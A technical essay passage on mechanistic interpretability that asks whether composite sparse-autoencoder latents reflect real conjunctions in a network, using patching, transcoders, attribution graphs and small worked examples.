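*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) shows that patching along v can change the behaviour as expected even when the model doesn't store the property along v. The direction v may combine a direction that varies with the input but doesn't affect the output with a dormant direction, which affects the output but normally stays constant. When v is patched, the variation in the first direction activates the dormant one.

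Their smallest example takes a number x and produces the activation (x, 0, x). The output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. (This version changes one sign, which makes no difference to the argument.) In normal use h₂ is always 0, and the later weights ignore h₁. Now patch from x = 5 into x = 1 along (0.71, 0.71, 0), which doesn't involve h₃ at all:

(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

The output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had moved the stored value. But the patch worked by setting h₂ to 2, a value that no input produces.

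A composite latent could mislead us in the same way. In case 3, its decoder vector follows a joint component that no later part of the network reads. If training has also given the vector a small part along a dormant direction, patching along it from a blue square into a red circle may change the output, which would lead us to mistake case 3 for case 4.

Makelov and colleagues found this effect in GPT-2 small. They trained a direction so that patching along it would make the model act as if the two names had appeared in the opposite order. They trained one such direction in the neurons of the eighth layer and another in the residual stream, the running sum of all earlier layers' outputs that carries information to later layers. The table shows how much patching reduced the difference between the logits of the right and wrong names, on average. A reduction of 100% means that the two logits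 are equal on average.

| What the patch replaces | Neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the component that the relevant later weights can read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

For the neurons, replacing one direction worked far better than replacing everything, which makes little sense if the model stores the order of the names in that direction. The researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. In the residual stream, the three results are similar, so the trained direction there probably carries the order.

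### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and see these results as facts about how networks distribute information. (Geiger is an author of both papers.) They argue that the test also rejects good directions. In the small example, h₃ carries the value, so (0, 0, 1) should pass. But its component that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5.

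This counterexample depends on the vector's length. The patching formula assumes a direction of length 1, and if we rescale (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length, the output is 5 again. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the failure worse, but the formula gives the opposite result. The misleading direction gives 2.6 without rescaling and also 5 with it, so the test doesn't distinguish the two directions in this network, with or without rescaling. The output depends on only one direction, and both candidates point along it once we remove the components that don't affect the output. The control is more informative in a layer where many directions affect the result of applying the later weights.

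Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. Patching along the neuron direction reversed the model's preference on only 4.2% of prompts, whereas they report about 85% for a reasoning task in their own work. They interpret the low rate as a failure to find any structure. The objection is reasonable for this task but weaker for a second experiment by Makelov and colleagues, in which patches in the larger GPT-2 XL changed the model's answers to factual questions. There too, the effect disappeared without the component that doesn't pass through the later weights. But the researchers trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it could easily have fit accidental features of that pair.

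The two sides mostly disagree about what a successful patch is evidence of. If the aim is to control a model, it may not matter that the patch uses a normally inactive pathway. For a composite latent, we want to know what the model does with ordinary blue squares, so a pathway that only the patch activates is misleading.

### Controls for a composite latent

Some precautions follow from this debate. Intervening on the residual stream is safer than intervening on a single layer of neurons, because information can't bypass the residual stream. Patching along the latent's direction should not work much better than replacing the whole activation. The values the patch gives to a reader should fall within the range that ordinary inputs produce.

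The substitution test is less likely to activate dormant pathways than patching into a red circle, because it starts from an input on which the latent fires. It can still push an activation in an unusual direction if the remainder contains noise, so we should compare the loss with the effect of subtracting random vectors of the same length, drawn with the same covariance as the activations.

A problem that is harder to fix is that the activation h₀ + u + v never occurs naturally in a network with a joint component, because the activation for every real blue square also includes w. A loss after substitution might therefore mean only that the model handles an unfamiliar activation badly.

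To help rule this out, we could add w to the activation for an input that lacks one of the parts, such as a blue circle in the game where only a blue square wins. In case 4, the model should then favour "wins", just as it should favour "loses" when w is removed from the activation for a blue square. General damage to the activation could explain why the model stops favouring "wins" for the blue square, but it would rarely make the model favour "wins" for the blue circle.

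## Which components compute the conjunction and which read it

Removing w can show that the output depends on the joint component, but not which part of the network is responsible. The output combines the effects of many later neurons and attention heads, and two of them may respond to blue squares for different reasons. To identify a real conjunction, we need to find the individual components that read w and the earlier ones that write it.

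### Two readers that respond to the same inputs

Suppose blue adds (1, 0, 0), square adds (0, 1, 0) and the joint component is (0, 0, 1), as in case 4. Two later neurons take this activation as input. The "sum reader" has weights 1, 1 and 0 and fires when the weighted sum is above 1.5. The "joint reader" has weights 0, 0 and 1 and fires above 0.5.

| Input | Activation | Sum reader | Joint reader |
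|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0, 0) | 0, off | 0, off |
| Blue only | (1, 0, 0) | 1, off | 0, off |
| Square only | (0, 1, 0) | 1, off | 0, off |
| Blue square | (1, 1, 1) | 2, on | 1, on |
| Blue only, doubled | (2, 0, 0) | 2, on | 0, off |
| Blue square without w | (1, 1, 0) | 2, on | 0, off |

The readers respond the same way to the four ordinary inputs. Doubling blue activates only the sum reader, because enough of one part can make up for the absence of the other. Deleting w stops only the joint reader from responding.

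However, a doubled activation may be unlike any that normally occur in the network, so the result can mislead in either direction. If a normalisation step rescales activations to length 1 before they reach the readers, (2, 0, 0) turns back into ordinary blue and the sum reader stays off. If the blue direction overlaps with w, so that blue alone gives (1, 0, 0.3), doubling it gives 0.6 in the third coordinate and the joint reader fires without a square. Weakening a part is often safer, since partial strengths are more likely to occur on real inputs. Reducing blue to 0.4 in a blue square gives (0.4, 1, 1), which turns off the sum reader but not the joint reader.

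When h₀ = 0, a neuron with weights r and threshold θ fires on a blue square if r·(u + v + w) > θ. It needs w to do so if r·(u + v) ≤ θ. A neuron can also need both w and the parts. For example, if r·u = r·v = 0.4, r·w = 1 and θ = 1.5, the neuron receives 1.8 from a blue square but only 1.4 from a blue circle with w added. The last test in the previous section, which adds w to a blue circle, would therefore miss this reader.

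### Reading the connections

When we know u, v and w, the simplest way to find readers is to take the dot product of each later neuron's input weights with each vector. In a language model, every later layer takes its input from the residual stream, so we can do this for neurons many layers away. The calculation covers only direct connections, and normalisation can change their strength from input to input.

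Weights are harder to interpret when we start from an SAE latent. Suppose a "blue square" latent reconstructs the whole activation (1, 1, 1). To find its input to a reader, we multiply its contribution by the reader's weights:

| Reader | Total input from the latent | Through blue | Through square | Through w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour reader, weights (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum reader, weights (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
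| Joint reader, weights (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All three readers connect strongly to the latent, but only one reads w. A diagram with an arrow from "blue square" to each reader would hide this difference, so we need to split each connection into the contributions from the parts and from the remainder.

Some connections also have no effect in practice. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) calculated the direct weights between millions of latents in a language model. Many of the strongest connections to a latent for naming a game came from latents with no clear relation to games. Two latents that never fire on the same input can still have a large weight between them, because so many directions share the residual stream. The researchers therefore multiplied each weight by the source latent's average activation on inputs where the target fires. The top-ranked connections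 then made more sense, but this ranking depends heavily on which latents fire together, and it works poorly for connections that suppress the target.

### Gradients and the network's own neurons

Gradients also capture indirect connections, because they include the effects of all the layers between the activation and a later neuron or the output. On a blue square, the sum reader's gradient is (1, 1, 0) and the joint reader's is (0, 0, 1), so a small change along w affects only the joint reader. On a blue circle, both neurons are off, so both gradients are zero. A gradient can therefore identify a reader only on inputs where that reader is active. It may also predict the effect of a large change badly.

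In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used gradients to trace circuits, which are groups of connected components that carry out one computation. They worked with the model's own neurons, so no learned dictionary could introduce a composite. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, had to choose a verb form that agreed with its subject, such as "are" after "The parents". To score each neuron, they multiplied its change between the singular and plural sentence by a gradient, calculated with the model's nonlinear steps fixed at their values for that sentence. They then kept the highest-scoring neurons and set all others to their average values.

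About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost completely, and removing them eliminated most of it. This was comparable to circuits built from SAE latents, so a circuit can be compact without an SAE, at least on this task. The neurons might still not correspond to single properties. A real conjunction can also be spread over many neurons, as in the construction by Hänni and colleagues, in which case no single neuron computes or reads it.

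Attribution scores can also be the same for a neuron that computes a conjunction and one that doesn't. On a blue square, the sum reader and a neuron with the same weights but a threshold of zero get the same scores, because blue and square each contribute 1 to both. But the neuron with the zero threshold also fires on blue circles. To show that a neuron computes a conjunction, we have to include its threshold or test it on the other three kinds of input.

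### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A transcoder is a sparse network trained to predict the output of one block of neurons, called an MLP, from the block's input. It only has to reconstruct what the block adds, whereas an SAE has to reconstruct everything in an activation, including what earlier layers stored. If blue and square are already in the residual stream and the block adds the joint component w, a transcoder latent for blue squares can write w alone. Deleting that latent's contribution then leaves blue and square in place, which makes it a better test of the joint component than deleting an SAE latent.

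A transcoder can still produce artifacts. If a block adds one vector for blue and another for square, the transcoder may merge them into one "blue square" latent for the same reason an SAE would.

Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads from one layer and can contribute to the outputs of all later MLPs. They built an attribution graph for a given prompt, with nodes that include the active latents, the words of the prompt and the possible next words. The value of each connection is the source latent's activation multiplied by its weight to the target, so the connections into a latent add up to its input before the threshold. The graph shows what activates a composite latent and what that latent feeds.

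To make these sums exact, the researchers kept attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed and added nodes for the transcoder's errors. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph doesn't explain why an attention head moves information from one word to another. This matters for conjunctions because a head can itself combine a property at one word with a property at another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the graphs to explain attention patterns in terms of interactions between features at different words.

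The graph also describes the transcoder's computation, which can differ from the model's. When the largest transcoder replaced the MLPs in an 18-layer language model, the most likely next word stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. Error nodes correct the activations for a particular prompt, but the model with the transcoder may still respond to changes differently from the original. One layer after a change, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the differences grew over later layers. The graph is therefore useful for finding possible readers, but we need to check them in the original model.

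### Training on later behaviour, and decomposing the weights

Another approach is to train an SAE to preserve the network's later behaviour instead of only its activations. In case 3, dropping w doesn't change that behaviour, so the training objective doesn't favour giving w a latent. But the objective still favours combining parts. In case 1, a "blue square" latent gives the colour and shape readers the same information as two separate latents, at a lower sparsity penalty. The SAE might also preserve behaviour through a route that the original network doesn't use.

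Parameter decomposition tries to write a network's weights as a sum of simple components, only a few of which the network needs on any one input. It then examines the directions that each component reads and writes. For the two neurons above, this could recover (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) as input directions, even though the same inputs activate both neurons. The method avoids assuming that one dictionary must describe the whole activation, but it assumes that the simplest components are the ones the network uses. It also still needs some measure of the components' effects to choose which are active on an input.

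### Finding the writers

We can trace w backwards with the two-by-two contrast. Because the residual stream is a running sum, its contrast is the sum of the contrasts of everything added to it:

w = Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ

where each Δ is the contrast of one component's output. The embedding at the noun contributes zero, since it doesn't depend on the colour. For a component with contrast Δ, its share of w is (Δ·w)/‖w‖², and the shares add up to 1. For example:

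| Component | Contrast of its output | Share of w |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layer | (0, 0.1, 0) | 0% |
| Earlier MLP | (0, −0.1, 0.8) | 80% |
| Later MLP | (0, 0, 0.2) | 20% |

The later MLP may only amplify what the earlier one wrote. To check, we can remove the earlier contribution to w and measure the later MLP's contrast again. If the contrast disappears, the later MLP was passing on a conjunction that already existed.

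A linear step cannot create a joint component from inputs that have none, so a nonlinear step, such as a neuron's threshold, attention or normalisation, must come before w first appears. A neuron that writes w can therefore be a sum reader of the layer before it. The network is then in case 2 at that earlier layer, and can be in case 4 after the neuron writes w.

### Pairs of final digits in addition

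The best positive example comes from arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete "calc: 36+59=" and traced the answer, 95, with a transcoder that had 30 million latents. In the resulting graph, one path estimates the sum and another calculates its last digit.

The last-digit path contains latents that respond to a pair of final digits. The researchers call them lookup-table features and write the one for 6 and 9 as "_6 + _9". Latents for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate it at the equals sign. It feeds latents for sums that end in 5 and also directly raises the scores of answers that end in 5. The latents for sums ending in 5 also receive input from other pairs, such as 7 and 8, and combine with the rough estimate to give 95.

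Arithmetic makes it possible to check a latent's response to every relevant input. Of the 10,000 addition problems with two numbers from 0 to 99, a latent for a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 9 should fire on 100, while a latent for any sum ending in 5 should fire on 1,000. Before making this check, the researchers had mistaken a "_6 + _9" latent for a "sum ends in 5" latent, because the texts that activated it usually continued with a number ending in 5.

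There is also a mathematical reason to expect a joint component, the same one that applied to XOR probes. Let f be the weighted input to a neuron, and suppose the layer it reads represents the two digits separately, with no joint component. Then

f(6 + 9) + f(7 + 8) = f(6 + 8) + f(7 + 9)

A neuron that detects sums ending in 5 would have to fire for both pairs on the left and for neither pair on the right, which is impossible. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that the network needs an intermediate step. In our terms, a neuron that responds correctly to all four pairs must read a joint component from the previous layer.

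This doesn't prove that the intermediate step uses a separate unit for each pair of digits. Let s be the sum of the two final digits, and consider three neurons whose outputs combine as follows:

ReLU(s − 14) − 2·ReLU(s − 15) + ReLU(s − 16)

The result is 1 when s is 15 and 0 for every other possible sum. Three more neurons can detect a sum of 5 in the same way. Together, the six neurons detect every sum that ends in 5, but none of them responds to only one pair of digits.

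The researchers also intervened in the original model. They changed the strength of each group of latents to the negative of its normal value and measured the effects on later latents and on the answer:

| What they suppressed | Effect |
|---|---|
| "Ends in 6" | Weakened the last-digit path, and the answer became 98 |
| "Ends in 9" | Weakened the last-digit path, and the answer became 91 |
| Rough size of either number | Weakened the size path but not the last-digit path |
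| "_6 + _9" | Spread the answer over a range of about 5 |
| "Sum ends in 95" | Spread the answer over a wider range |

Suppressing either digit left the size path mostly intact, so the two paths are at least partly separate. But both interventions change the conjunction's inputs, so they can't show whether later components read w. The result for "_6 + _9" is more direct evidence. The model kept an approximate answer but lost the exact last digit, as we would expect if later components use this latent to find that digit.

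This intervention still does not cleanly remove w, because changing a latent from 1 to −1 subtracts twice its contribution and gives it a negative strength, which never occurs in normal use. The researchers also kept attention patterns fixed and chose the range of layers where each intervention had the largest effect. Setting the latent to zero while leaving the separate digits in place would be closer to the test we need. The substitution test could then check whether the latent's contribution contains anything beyond the digits' own directions.

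### Could the transcoder have introduced the pairs?

I think the joint component for final digits is very likely real, but the division into pairs is less certain. Suppose the model used the six neurons above. On 36 + 59, four of them would be active, while a transcoder could reproduce their combined output with a single "_6 + _9" latent. It couldn't use a single "sum ends in 5" latent at that layer, because its latents also apply a threshold to a weighted sum and so have the same constraint as the neurons. Training the transcoder to be sparse would therefore tend to produce a list of pairs, even if the model had no such list.

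Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their latents may not be the simplest way to divide the computation, and that the lookup features seem to result from the architecture of both the model and the transcoder. They found similar features in their 18-layer model, but they used a transcoder there too. They also compare their results with those of Nikankin and colleagues, who found simple arithmetic rules in a language model's own neurons. The neuron result supports the general picture that several partial calculations combine, but it is weaker evidence that each pair has a separate latent.

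Comparing the activity of the original model's neurons at the equals sign, without using a transcoder, could help distinguish the six-neuron scheme from a lookup table. In the six-neuron scheme, 36 + 59 and 37 + 58 produce identical activity because the final digits add up to 15 in both, whereas in a lookup table they activate different neurons.

### Do specific and general features have different effects?

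If a specific latent is only a more detailed label for a general one, we might expect the two to affect the output similarly. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, compared these effects for the days of the week. They factored MLP activations into groups of neurons that tend to be active together, and gave each group a non-negative strength on each input. The groups for different days shared a core of neurons, but each also had neurons of its own.

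The researchers then gave GPT-2 Large the prompt "I think that" and amplified each set of neurons. The shared neurons raised the logits of all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. The neurons specific to each day raised that day's logit by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered the logits of other days in 40 of 42 comparisons. So the day-specific neurons help select one day over the others, in addition to strengthening the general idea of a day of the week.

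Shafran and colleagues argue that feature splitting in SAEs, where a large dictionary replaces a general latent with several specific ones, may reflect how the model builds specific features rather than a by-product of SAE training. The different effects support this, but they don't show that "Monday" is a conjunction, because a shared "weekday" part and a separate "which day" part could add up. If so, amplifying the shared neurons and Monday's own neurons together should raise Monday's logit by about 5.8 + 2.0 = 7.8. A clearly different increase would be evidence of an interaction, although later saturation or normalisation could also cause it.

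The same latent can have different effects in different contexts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed individual latents from SAE reconstructions of one layer of Gemma 2 2B. For each latent, they measured how the model's logits changed across up to 64 contexts and checked whether these changes pointed in a common direction.

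Of the 10,632 latents that the researchers had selected for a task about cities and countries and that had enough data, only 25 had one consistent direction of effect. Between 14% and 36% of these latents, depending on the type of SAE, had effects with some simpler structure, usually a few directions. Latents involved in tasks such as copying words or applying rules from the prompt were even less regular, and only six of 239 had either a single direction or a small set of directions. This makes sense because a latent that helps copy a word should favour "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another.

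Hoang and colleagues didn't separate composite latents from others, so we can't use their results to estimate how often composites are genuine. But the results do show that we can't identify which component reads a latent from the latent's average effect on the output. In case 1, removing a "blue square" latent would affect colour words in some prompts and shape words in others. A genuine conjunction could also have varied effects if several components read it. We would learn more by removing the composite and its parts separately in the same contexts and checking whether the composite has effects that the parts can't explain.

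### When readers use different bases

One interpretability researcher has argued that a composite latent can be a conjunction for one circuit and a sum of parts for another, because different circuits may divide the same activation in different ways.

Suppose a language model represents 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional space. The 50 basic directions stand for attributes such as size, furriness and tail length, and each animal is a combination of them. Some circuits read the "elephant" direction to recall facts about elephants. Others read the "furriness" direction to predict an allergy, or the "size" direction when processing animals, houses or economies. The animals and the attributes are both features in this report's sense, because the model represents and uses them.

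The activation for an elephant equals both the elephant vector and the sum of the elephant's attribute vectors. A dictionary can't add both at full strength, because the result would be twice the activation. With a dictionary of animals, the circuit that reads size connects weakly to 1,000 latents. With a dictionary of attributes, the circuit for elephant facts connects to 50 latents. Including both at half strength makes every circuit look complicated, because each one receives half its input from the wrong kind of latent.

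The sum reader from the start of this section has weights 1, 1 and 0, so it reads a single direction halfway between blue and square. A single composite latent along this direction describes its input perfectly, even if w is zero. For a colour reader, the same latent mixes blue, which it uses, with square, which it ignores.

The strongest reply is that an animal with no component of its own is only shorthand for its attributes. If an elephant and a rabbit had the same 50 attributes, the model couldn't distinguish them. On this view, the attributes are the basic units because they can vary freely, and the "elephant" latent is a composite like "blue square". A critic added that a model with a separate elephant direction could attach new facts to it, while in the imagined model old and new circuits might test slightly different lists of attributes and share no concept of an elephant.

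The researcher accepted that the imagined model can't vary an animal's attributes without limit, but said some combinations are still special because circuits respond to them. He suggested also giving each animal in the example its own random component, and expected the problem to remain if some circuits read whole animals and others read attributes.

I think the reply is right about what the layer represents, and the original argument is right about what the circuits use. Whether the activation for elephants contains a joint component, beyond the components for their attributes, doesn't depend on the later circuits that read it. But whether the combination is a useful unit depends on those circuits, as does the difference between cases 3 and 4 when w is present.

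The researcher guessed that circuits with different bases are common but gave no measurements. We could estimate how common they are by splitting a composite latent's connection to each later reader into contributions from the parts and from w, then deleting w to see which readers depend on it. A single latent could be a genuine conjunction for one attention head and a sum of separate parts for most of the neurons around it.
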